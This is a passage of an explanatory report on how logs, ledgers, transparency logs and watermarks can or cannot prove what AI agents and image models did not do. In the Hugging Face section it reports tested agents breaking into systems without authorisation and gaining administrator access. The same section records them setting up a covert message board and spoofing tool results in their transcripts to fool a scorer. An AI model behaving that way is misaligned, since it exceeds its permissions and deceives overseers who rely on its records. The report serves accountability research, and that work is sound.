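An auditor without trusted hardware can instead rerun the software. In PeerReview, every machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Suppose the agent's machine wants to send a deletion request to a database server that another company runs. The exchange has four steps:

1. The agent's machine enters the request in its log, then sends the request with a signed hash that covers this entry and everything before it.
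2. The database server checks the signature and discards the request if it is invalid.
3. If the signature is valid, the server enters the request in its own log and returns a signed hash as a receipt.
4. Other machines, which serve as witnesses, later obtain the log. They give its recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software and compare the outputs with those in the log.

An honest server won't act on a request without a signed commitment to the log, much as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate. If the company later removes the entry, its log no longer matches the hash that the server holds. Witnesses for Certificate Transparency-style logs check only that the log has grown consistently, whereas PeerReview's witnesses also check that the recorded behaviour follows from the recorded inputs.

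PeerReview can detect a fault only if it affects a message that reaches a correctly working machine, directly or through other machines. If the company runs both the agent and the database, it can delete the customer's data without sending a message to anyone else. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault nobody else can observe has little practical importance. That argument is less reassuring to the customer, who may not discover the deletion until she asks for her data months later.

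The method also requires that the software always produce the same outputs from the same starting state and inputs, and that either the machine being checked or at least one of its witnesses be honest. To apply the system to a file server, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change the Linux file system so that it behaved predictably. When each server had two witnesses, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. Postponing the replay until quiet periods restored almost all of the lost throughput during short bursts of requests.

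*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extends this to programs not modified for replay. The program runs inside a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer, whose monitor records network messages and unpredictable events such as timer interrupts. An auditor with the same starting image can then reproduce the run exactly. She doesn't have to trust the monitor, because if the operator tampers with the software or the log, no correct run will match the messages she received.

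The researchers tested the system on Counter-Strike, an online game in which some players run altered software to cheat. It could detect all 26 cheats the researchers had downloaded. It reduced the frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and produced 148 MB of compressed log per hour for each player.

An AI agent complicates replay because its software takes instructions from a language model. The company could log each of the model's replies as an input and replay the rest of the software. But replay can't show that an input is genuine. Haeberlen and his colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The company could replace the reply that ordered the deletion with a harmless one and cut the deletion from the log. The replay would then match the log, and only a record held by someone else, such as an honest database server, would expose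 the change. If a separate provider ran the model and signed its replies, the company couldn't invent a replacement.

The four approaches rely on different people and machines:

| Source of coverage | What it assumes | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | an honest operator and no way around the gate | a check and a write before every action | actions with credentials that work elsewhere |
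| Record kept by the other side | an honest service that records every call | about 0.45 ms per receipt in Figuera's test, plus submission to a log | actions that involve no such service |
| Attested hardware | a sound chip and kernel, and correctly inspected software | special hardware and an inspection of every release | actions from other machines |
| Replay | repeatable software and honest auditors | throughput down to a third in PeerReview with two witnesses | false inputs and messages that no honest machine receives |

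### Checking a sample

If the customer can obtain a second record, she can test the company's log without a proof of absence. She picks actions from the second record and asks the company for an inclusion proof for each. If the company can't supply a proof for an action that definitely took place, its log is incomplete. In a log of 100,000 entries, each proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

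The sample must come from the second record, just as an auditor looking for missing sales starts with the delivery notes. The company must publish its tree head before the customer chooses the sample, or it could add the missing entries once it knew which ones she would check. Both records must use the same identifier for each action, so that she knows which log entry to look for.

Suppose the second record contains 100,000 actions, of which ten are missing from the log. A randomly chosen action has a 0.01% chance of being one of the ten. If the customer makes n independent random checks, and may pick the same action more than once, the chance that she finds at least one omission is:

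```
P = 1 − (1 − 10/100,000)^n

n = 1,000:    P = 1 − 0.9999^1,000   = about 9.5%
n = 30,000:   P = 1 − 0.9999^30,000  = about 95%
```

She does slightly better by never checking the same action twice. The chance with 30,000 checks then rises to about 97%, and about 26,000 are enough for 95%. The result depends heavily on how many actions are missing:

| Actions missing from the log | Chance of finding one, 1,000 different checks | Chance of finding one, 30,000 different checks |
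|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |

If 300 actions were missing from the log, a sample of 1,000 would contain no omissions only about 5% of the time. A sample with no omissions therefore gives the customer good evidence that fewer than 300 are missing, but she learns very little from it about whether one particular deletion is missing.

Haeberlen and colleagues say that spot checks, in which auditors replay only parts of a log, work best when a fault is likely to recur and each instance does limited harm. But one incorrect step in an unchecked part can change a machine permanently, and later parts may then look correct. They suggest checking a random sample and every part where a fault could have lasting effects.

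The customer should therefore check every deletion in the second record and a random sample of the other actions. If software can read both records, it may be easier to compare all 100,000 actions. Sampling is more useful when each check requires a person's judgement, or when the other party will disclose only part of its record.

The overall rate of omissions can also mislead someone looking for one kind of event, such as deletions. A log that lacks ten of 100,000 actions is 99.99% complete, but if those ten were the only deletions, it records none of them.

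## What can logs prove about what an AI agent did not do?

The record of what an AI agent did usually comes from the agent's own software. A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, runs any tool call in the reply and passes the result back. The harness also saves the record of the run, so the customer who asks about `delete_database` will probably receive a file that the harness wrote, and the harness may have left things out.

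In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider can check such a file. This is the hash-chain experiment that Zhao cites.

### Records with a single writer

Dai and colleagues first searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. None of them kept one. Three kept an audit log to which they only added entries, but the framework itself wrote that log.

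A language model made these verdicts and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework with a checkable record. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, but two people rechecked 33 verdicts about other features and agreed with 26, just short of the researchers' 80% standard. The audit covered only software with public code, so it left out products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

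A hash chain would be easy to add but wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers gave one to aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a claim, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider hashed the false record as it wrote it and nobody changed it afterwards.

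Records can also have gaps without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, ran 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 19 of its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, and 21 of the missing calls were in replies that contained several. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers couldn't explain the last two. When SWE-agent rejected a reply, it prompted the model to try again but saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

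How often this happens depends on the model. SWE-agent's records contained misleading gaps or labels in 15 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 by a stricter count, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all were SWE-agent's.

SWE-agent didn't run the calls it refused. A log that omits those calls might still support the claim that the software never ran `delete_database`, but it couldn't support the claim that the model never generated that call.

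### Looking for signs of a false record

To test whether a careful reader could notice that a record is false, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses work on 14 programming tasks. Eight recreated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. The researchers then copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, changed or added one message, tool call or tool output in each copy.

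Three language models and 20 people judged whether records had been altered. They saw one copy at a time and didn't know which kind it was. For the human readers, the verdict on each copy was the majority of three people. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to a reader who starts with a 10% suspicion that a record is false:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered | Remaining chance of alteration if the reader sees nothing wrong |
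|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 3% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records as altered. For a record with a 10% chance of having been altered, an alarm from Gemini raises that chance to only about 18%, while an alarm from Claude raises it to about 50%. These rates are for careful forgeries, made with a method the researchers refined until a model that saw both copies side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

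Omissions matter most to someone who wants to know what an agent didn't do, and they were especially hard to spot. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts:

| Aider's record | Claude doubted it | DeepSeek doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| One reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False claim about tests added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

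Neither model could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude was much better at detecting the false claim about tests, because the record contained no output from such a test run. A missing reply doesn't necessarily leave a contradiction like this.

Using the record, the same models named the fault in the program in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. Their estimates were 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the results of a mechanical check. A model's convincing explanation of a run is therefore poor evidence that the record is complete.

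### Comparing the harness with a second record

A harness has to call the model and act on the machine, however it keeps its record. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness. One program logged every request to the model and every reply, and another logged the processes that started and the files that changed. They call the second record a ledger.

Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record to find messages the harness omitted, invented or changed. This comparison found all 28 of aider's false records.

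A harder test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek, a model the researchers hadn't used when writing their rules. The software checked each record without access to the original and found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. But harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, so the software needs a list of exceptions. With only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After they had seen the records and extended the list, it wrongly flagged one.

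To get a fairer false-alarm rate, the researchers fixed the rules and exceptions before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The software found 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. It reported no invented or changed text in the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really lost. When the researchers compared each of the 199 unaltered records from these two tests with the ledger from a different task, the software flagged all of them, so the rules weren't simply too lenient to raise an alarm.

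The researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules. The software found 52 of 56 alterations and again reported no invented or changed text in the 56 unaltered records.

These results show how well the ledger exposes faults in the harness's record. They don't directly measure how much the ledger misses, because the researchers used it as the standard of comparison. A customer with access to the ledger would search it for `delete_database` herself, and her conclusion would depend on the ledger being complete.

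There is some evidence that it was. OpenAI, which provides GPT-5.5, stores its own copy of each call to the model. The researchers retrieved the copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Those copies also matched, but the researchers had no outside check on the remaining calls.

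A ledger of model traffic can also accurately record a false result. In another experiment, added software changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the ledger received it. The ledger's other half held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. Exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

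The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A repaired check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from a harness called cline. Repeated text can also hide omissions. In an earlier test, most of the omissions and other changes that the software missed were in records that still held a second copy of the same text.

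Dai and colleagues state several other limits. Their ledger doesn't verify the prompts that a harness writes into its record. A harness doesn't send a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger holds only that output's exit code, not its text. The study used five harnesses, one operator, and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, but real agents may run for days.

Most importantly, the ledger's operator must be honest. If the agent's company runs the ledger, the customer has two records from the same company. The model provider's copy is then the only independent record, and it can show the model's tool calls but not everything the software did.

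### Five recording points and numbered channels

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a more extensive design for groups of agents that work together. They assume that the agents know someone will investigate them and that part of the logging system may be working with them. HANSARD therefore puts recording points outside the agents' control at five places:

- calls to a model
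- calls to a tool
- messages to another agent
- writes to memory
- delegation of a task to another agent

At each point, a separate program signs the entries with a key in protected hardware, links them in a hash chain and regularly publishes the root hash. It numbers the entries on each channel consecutively, so gaps can be detected while the system is still running. This doesn't reveal a missing last entry or an event that the recording program never numbered. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder can't be defeated within one organisation, and rely on records from other organisations to contradict it.

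The numbers also don't cover a channel that nobody records. HANSARD therefore requires the operator to sign and publish a list of the recorded channels, and of the unrecorded ones it knows about, before the system starts. A court could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or the operator had never promised to collect it. But the operator can list only the channels it has thought of. HANSARD describes a design, not a working system, and leaves open whether recording at all five points would be affordable in practice.

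### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the six days they spent at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had two main records:

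- **The agents' messages.** The agents had set up a message board without permission inside Artifactory, a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. They wrote messages by creating folders with the text in their names. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the copy contained more than 70,000 messages and files.
- **Transcripts of about 1,300 runs.** OpenAI's systems recorded these, including the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion and, later, for the message board's address.

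The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. It told them it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had.

The investigators had both the board and the transcripts, so they could test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased some actions, and some transcripts ended early. The test couldn't measure actions that left no message on the board, and the investigators found that agents had also communicated in other places.

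The agents had also tampered with the transcripts as OpenAI's systems were recording them. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had cheated, so they found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. At least 96 transcripts contained false tool results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

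Wijk and colleagues list several things that they couldn't rule out:

- Agents may have faked tool results more subtly in other transcripts. The cases they found were small, obvious tests.
- Agents may have changed or deleted messages on the board. The investigators saw only failed attempts, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy.
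- Agents may have edited their transcripts afterwards. The investigators found no successful case, but a reset that erased an agent's recent actions could also have erased the evidence.
- The AI that helped with the analysis may have misled them. There was too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The investigators therefore had much stronger evidence for what the agents did than for what they didn't do. The messages show that agents coordinated the attack. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully editing its past transcript, but one could have gone undetected because the records were incomplete and the agents had been trying to falsify them.

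### Four denials and the records that could settle them

Suppose the agent's company tells the customer that its agent never called `delete_database`. If the company means that the model never requested the tool, the model provider's stored replies could show whether this is true, as long as the provider supplies all of them and the agent used no other model. If the company means that the agent didn't delete the data by any route, the customer needs the database server's log. That log must cover every deletion, whichever program or credential caused it, and the company must not be able to change it. A list of processes on the agent's machine wouldn't be enough, because it might show that a test suite started but not which commands the suite sent to the database.

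The mail gateway's log can show that the agent sent no email outside the firm only if the log is complete for the period and, as in Zhao's example, the agent had no way around the gateway. An agent that can browse the web could use an outside webmail service, so the firm would have to block such services or show from a network record that the agent never contacted one.

To show that the agent contacted no outside host, the company needs a record at the only exit from the agent's network. Dai and colleagues built such an exit for their 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Each agent could reach the outside only through a logging program that forwarded its calls to the model, and no other outside connection succeeded. But the model provider is itself an outside host, so the company has to name the hosts the agent was allowed to contact and deny only that it contacted any others.

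An agent can also get around network restrictions through a permitted service. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI reports that they gained it by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, which they were allowed to use. A log at the edge of an agent's environment might have shown only traffic to Artifactory. The record therefore has to include connections that permitted services make on the agent's behalf.

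An agent's network record may not reveal every host the agent reached indirectly. According to OpenAI, one agent had an outside screenshot service open a page whose code contacted other websites. OpenAI's own network record could show the connection to the screenshot service, but not necessarily the service's connections to those websites.

No record could settle a claim that the agent did not intend to deceive. A model's written account of its reasons doesn't reliably show what caused its behaviour, so HANSARD keeps such accounts as material to be explained rather than as evidence of cause. A passage in which an agent plans to fake its transcript is still good evidence that it meant to mislead someone, and Wijk and colleagues found several. Finding no such passage is much weaker evidence of honesty.

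Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. But the investigators warn in their full report that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically when analysing transcripts, so the analysis may have been too charitable.

The company could make a narrower claim that people can check against records, such as that its agent never reported that a test had passed when it had failed. Exit codes could reveal a false report, but not whether the agent made it deliberately.

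### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Their logs must cover events that help to:

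- identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitor the system after it goes on the market
- let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Article 12 sets more detailed minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log the start and end time of each use.

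These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 doesn't require anyone other than the company to write or hold the log. It also doesn't require a hash chain, an outside witness or a second record, and it sets no test for whether the log is complete. It doesn't specify whether an agent's log must include every tool call, or calls that the harness refused. Many agents won't be high-risk systems, so the Article won't apply to them.

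Article 26(6) separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short compared with how long intrusions can go unnoticed and lawsuits can take. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, even if the operator deletes the contents earlier, which would at least let someone check a surviving copy.

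Sardianos and colleagues also point out that the Act's duties assume an operator who controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation may hold only part of the record. A customer could receive a complete log from one company and still not know what another company's agent did with the task.

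## Can a provider prove that its model refused a request or never produced an output?

When an agent deletes a database, the company hosting it may have its own record of the deletion. A refusal seldom leaves a record outside the provider's systems, because the user receives at most a short message. If the provider later says that it blocked a request, other people usually can't verify the claim.

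Suppose a woman finds a fake nude image of herself online. The provider of an image model tells her it refused a request to make such an image from her photo, and that its model never produced the file she found. The provider could have logged the refusal when it happened. Its claim about the file is harder to prove, because the file may have changed since somebody made it.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images by typing a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026. In October, it reported that it had used its legal powers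 to examine how X assessed risks and handled users' reports, but it had not yet reached a provisional finding.

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a way to make refusals checkable and cites the Grok incident as its motive. Kamimura writes that Grok generated "millions of harmful images" while its provider claimed that moderation was working, but gives no source for that number. Kamimura also writes that outsiders could not verify whether refusals occurred or whether the provider enforced its safeguards.

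Reuters tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, as bdnews24 reported in *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). One such image is enough to show that a safeguard failed, but prompting Grok couldn't show Reuters how many requests from other people the model had refused.

Kamimura's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and version 04, dated 24 October 2026, expires in April 2027. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation and says that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in this format.

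### Four kinds of entry

The draft defines four types of log entry:

- **ATTEMPT**: the system received a request.
- **DENY**: the system refused it.
- **GENERATE**: the system produced content.
- **ERROR**: the system failed for a technical reason.

The last three are outcomes, and each must name the ATTEMPT it belongs to. For the woman's photo, the entries might look like this, in shortened form:

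```
ATTEMPT  A17  14:03:45  prompt hash 7c1e...  input: text+image
DENY     D52  14:03:46  for A17              category: NCII_RISK
```

NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery. The ATTEMPT must contain a hash of the prompt and must not contain the prompt itself, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. It may also contain hashes of any uploaded images, a pseudonym for the user, and the names of the model and content policy.

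The software must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. Otherwise, the provider could wait for the decision and log only the requests that make it look good. Once the ATTEMPT is registered, a provider that hides the result leaves an ATTEMPT without an outcome, which an auditor can see.

Kamimura's "completeness invariant" requires exactly one outcome for every registered ATTEMPT. The totals must therefore satisfy:

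```
ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR
```

Equal totals aren't enough, because one ATTEMPT could have two outcomes and another none. An auditor has to match the entries one by one.

The four types suit a chatbot less well than an image service, where a filter either blocks a request or lets it through. When a language model answers "I can't help with that", its software has successfully generated text, so something has to recognise that text as a refusal before it can be logged as DENY. The draft also has no type for an answer that refuses part of a request and fulfils the rest.

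### What a balanced log can hide

Suppose the service receives 1,000 requests. It refuses 350, generates images for 640, and fails on 10. The provider can then falsify the log in several ways:

| What the provider does | Totals | Do they balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs everything correctly | 1,000 = 350 + 640 + 10 | yes |
| Removes one GENERATE | 1,000 ≠ 350 + 639 + 10 | no |
| Removes an ATTEMPT and its GENERATE | 999 = 350 + 639 + 10 | yes |
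| Records a generated image as a refusal | 1,000 = 351 + 639 + 10 | yes |
| Never logs one request or its image | 999 = 350 + 639 + 10 | yes |

Removing the pair is a deletion, so an earlier commitment can expose it. If the provider has registered all 2,000 entries with an outside log and later gives an auditor only 1,998, the signed tree head will show that two are missing. Kamimura makes the same point and suggests using either the outside log or a published batch with a fixed event count as the commitment.

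A commitment can't expose the false refusal, because the entry was already false when the provider committed to it. According to Kamimura, the record establishes that the provider claimed a refusal and when it did so, but not that the refusal was correct. The user who received the image could contradict the entry, but someone who asked for a fake nude has little reason to come forward.

The scheme cannot reveal a request that was never logged. Kamimura acknowledges this and adds that even trusted hardware wouldn't by itself establish that the system logged every request. Establishing that would require either a gate that every request must pass through or a second record outside the provider's control.

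The timing rule also doesn't stop a provider from discarding entries before they are registered. The software must create the ATTEMPT before the safety check, but the draft only recommends registering it with an outside log, and sets no deadline. It suggests registering entries daily for a basic deployment and within seconds for the most demanding one. A provider that registers once a day could generate an image in the morning, see a complaint about it in the afternoon, and discard both entries before anyone else has a commitment to them. To close this gap, the provider would have to obtain proof of registration before starting the safety check, which would slow down every request.

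An ATTEMPT may also lack an outcome simply because the request is still running or waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura recommends that providers state the longest this may take. Without such a limit, a provider could describe an awkward request as "in progress" indefinitely.

### What a receipt proves

The outside log in Kamimura's proposal follows an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues define SCITT in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Unlike Kamimura's draft, RFC 9943 is on the IETF's standards track. SCITT is mainly for statements about software, such as a list of a program's components, but it allows other kinds.

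Registration works as follows:

1. The issuer, here the AI provider, signs a statement.
2. An organisation called a transparency service checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

The sample receipt in the RFC is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof for the email in the agent's log. Every service must support inclusion proofs, but Birkholz and colleagues mention proofs of absence only as something some data structures might also support. Even a service that offered such proofs could prove only that nobody had registered a matching statement.

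Birkholz and colleagues write in the RFC that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can make false statements or submit some statements and withhold others. They advise people not to accept a statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust.

That advice works for website certificates because browsers enforce a similar rule. But image viewers and social networks display a picture even if its maker never registered a GENERATE entry for it. A provider that wants to hide an image therefore loses nothing by leaving it out of the log.

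### "Cryptographic Proof of Non-Generation"

Kamimura's organisation, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, makes a much stronger claim in *Proving What AI Didn't Generate*, an article for software developers. The article presents CAP-SRP, the draft's companion specification, as "Cryptographic Proof of Non-Generation" and says a provider could show "the cryptographic proof we never generated it in the first place".

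The article bases this on a property it calls "Omission Resistance", meaning that leaving an entry out would require breaking the hash chain. That definition confuses omission with deletion, because a chain can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote.

The draft itself never supported the claim. The summary of version 01, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, dated 29 January 2026, said that the draft covers logged refusals and doesn't provide cryptographic proof about unlogged ones. Some later wording was still too strong. In version 03, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents selective logging". Version 04 instead says that creating it first makes selective logging detectable among registered ATTEMPTs, and adds the warning about removing an ATTEMPT together with its outcome.

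The article also says a regulator could check a single refusal by hashing the prompt from a complaint, searching the log for that hash, and treating a matching refusal as confirmation. This check would fail for every refusal that the article's sample code had logged, because the logging function stores the prompt's hash only with the attempt, but the checking function looks for it in the refusal.

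A repaired version would have a more serious flaw, because the check stops at the first matching refusal and ignores everything else. If the service refused a prompt on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday, the regulator would see a verified refusal while the image from Tuesday circulated online. To verify the claim that the service refused every request with this prompt, the regulator would have to find all matching attempts and check that each ended in a refusal. Even then, the check would miss a prompt that differed by one word, because its hash would be different.

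*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a related draft on record-keeping for AI decisions in general, has a similar problem. It correctly distinguishes integrity from completeness, but the remedy it proposes is inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and sequence numbers, which can reveal deleted entries but not events that were never logged. It also lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, although the Article doesn't mention it.

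### Testing refusals with planted requests

Another individual draft records tests instead of users' requests. Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, proposes a signed report called a Refusal Digest for systems that control what AI agents may do. The operator starts a fresh, isolated copy of the system and attacks it in several ways. For each attack the report contains:

- what the attacker tried
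- the exact error message with which the system refused
- the types of event that the log would contain if the attack had succeeded
- the complete signed log of the attempt

Anyone can prove that a log contains none of the forbidden events by reading all of it, which is manageable because each log covers a single attempt. The identifiers in each log depend on a fresh number called a seed, so an operator can't present an old log under a new seed.

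The report's scope is narrow, as Sabey acknowledges. The operator runs and signs its own tests, and the report doesn't show that they tested the same version of the software that customers use. It also covers only the attacks in its test set, and only while the tests are running, so an operator could publish flawless reports even if its system failed against other attacks or between test runs.

Outside testers could use planted requests to check a refusal log too. They would send requests from ordinary accounts, keep their own record of the exact prompts and results, and later ask for the matching log entries. If the provider's software randomly left 1% of requests out of the log, 300 planted requests would all appear in it only about 5% of the time. The test is much weaker if the provider can recognise the testers or leaves out only images that have caused complaints.

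### Guessing what users asked for

Storing hashes instead of prompts does not reliably keep the prompts secret. Many prompts are short and predictable, so an attacker can hash likely guesses, such as prompts containing a particular person's name, and compare the results with the log. The same attack works on hashed names in DNSSEC. If the entry also contains a pseudonym that the attacker can link to a user, the attacker learns what that user asked for.

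Kamimura suggests restricting access to the log, limiting how fast people can query it, and deleting entries after a time. Limits on queries don't help once somebody has a copy of the log. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent guessing, but a regulator would then need to get that value from the provider to look up a prompt.

The same weakness could help the woman. If the log includes hashes of uploaded images, she could hash her original photo and find out whether anyone had submitted it. But the hash field is optional, and the search works only if the uploader used exactly the same file.

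### A file that matches nothing

A lookup seems to be enough to prove the provider's other claim, that its model never produced the image. The provider could hash every output and keep the hashes in a sparse Merkle tree, then hash the woman's file and give her a short proof that this hash is not in the tree. The draft supports part of this with a field for the output's hash, but that field is also optional.

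The proof would be valid but nearly useless, because it would show only that the provider's model never produced those exact bytes. Changing a single pixel or word gives the file an unrelated hash. People rarely need to make such a change on purpose, because social networks often compress uploaded images and a screenshot creates a new file. A matching hash would be strong evidence that the model did produce the file.

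Providers can also attach a signed label to each image to record where the image came from. A missing label is only weak evidence that a provider's model didn't produce the image, because a screenshot usually doesn't copy the label.

### Searching for similar images

A similarity search can match an image despite small changes to it. In one simple method, software shrinks each image to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares, then makes a 64-bit fingerprint by writing 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. Compressing the image or altering a pixel usually changes few or none of these bits, so the software looks for stored fingerprints that differ from the image's own in at most, say, 10 bits.

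If the fingerprints of unrelated images were as random as coin tosses, two would be this close about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a billion stored images would return about ten false matches. Real images would probably produce more, because many share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

For a denial, missed matches are a bigger problem than false ones. If someone mirrors the image, crops it, or pastes the woman's face and body onto another background, the fingerprint may change completely. A stricter limit on differing bits reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The miss rate depends on how people alter the images, so a provider can't measure it once and apply it to every case.

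The search also covers only the outputs that the provider stored. A proof system such as V3DB could show that the provider searched a committed collection correctly, but not that the collection includes every image its model made.

### Looking for a watermark

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider's software puts into each output. With a watermark, the provider doesn't need to keep an archive. The error rates are easiest to work out for text.

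In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before it chooses each word. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Someone who doesn't know the key will use about 50% green words. Suppose the model uses 70%. A detector with the key counts the green words and reports a watermark if there are far more than chance would explain, for instance at least 129 in a text of 200 words:

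| Text | Expected green words | Chance that the detector reports a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words by a person | 100 | less than 0.003% |
| 200 words by the model | 140 | about 96% |
| The same text after a person rewrites one half | 120 | about 10% |
| 50 words by the model, with a limit of 40 green words | 35 | about 8% |

These figures are calculated from the assumed 70%, treating each word as independent, rather than measured on a real product. Repeated phrases would make a detector less reliable. The detector would flag fewer than 3 in 100,000 texts written by people but miss nine out of ten short texts written by the model, so a detector can be excellent at confirming that the model wrote a text and still be poor at ruling it out.

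Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider's model wrote a 200-word letter. If the detector finds no watermark, that chance falls to about 4% when nobody has edited the letter, but only to about 47% when someone has rewritten half of it. The reader usually doesn't know whether the letter has been edited.

Image watermarks involve the same trade-off, although the software hides the pattern in pixels. The provider must also have watermarked every output from the start, because a detector introduced in June can't help with an image that the model made in March. If only the provider has the key, the woman has to trust its report that the detector found nothing.

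### Models that run elsewhere

All these methods assume that the model runs on the provider's servers. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Requests to that copy don't reach the provider, so the provider's software writes no ATTEMPT and stores no output.

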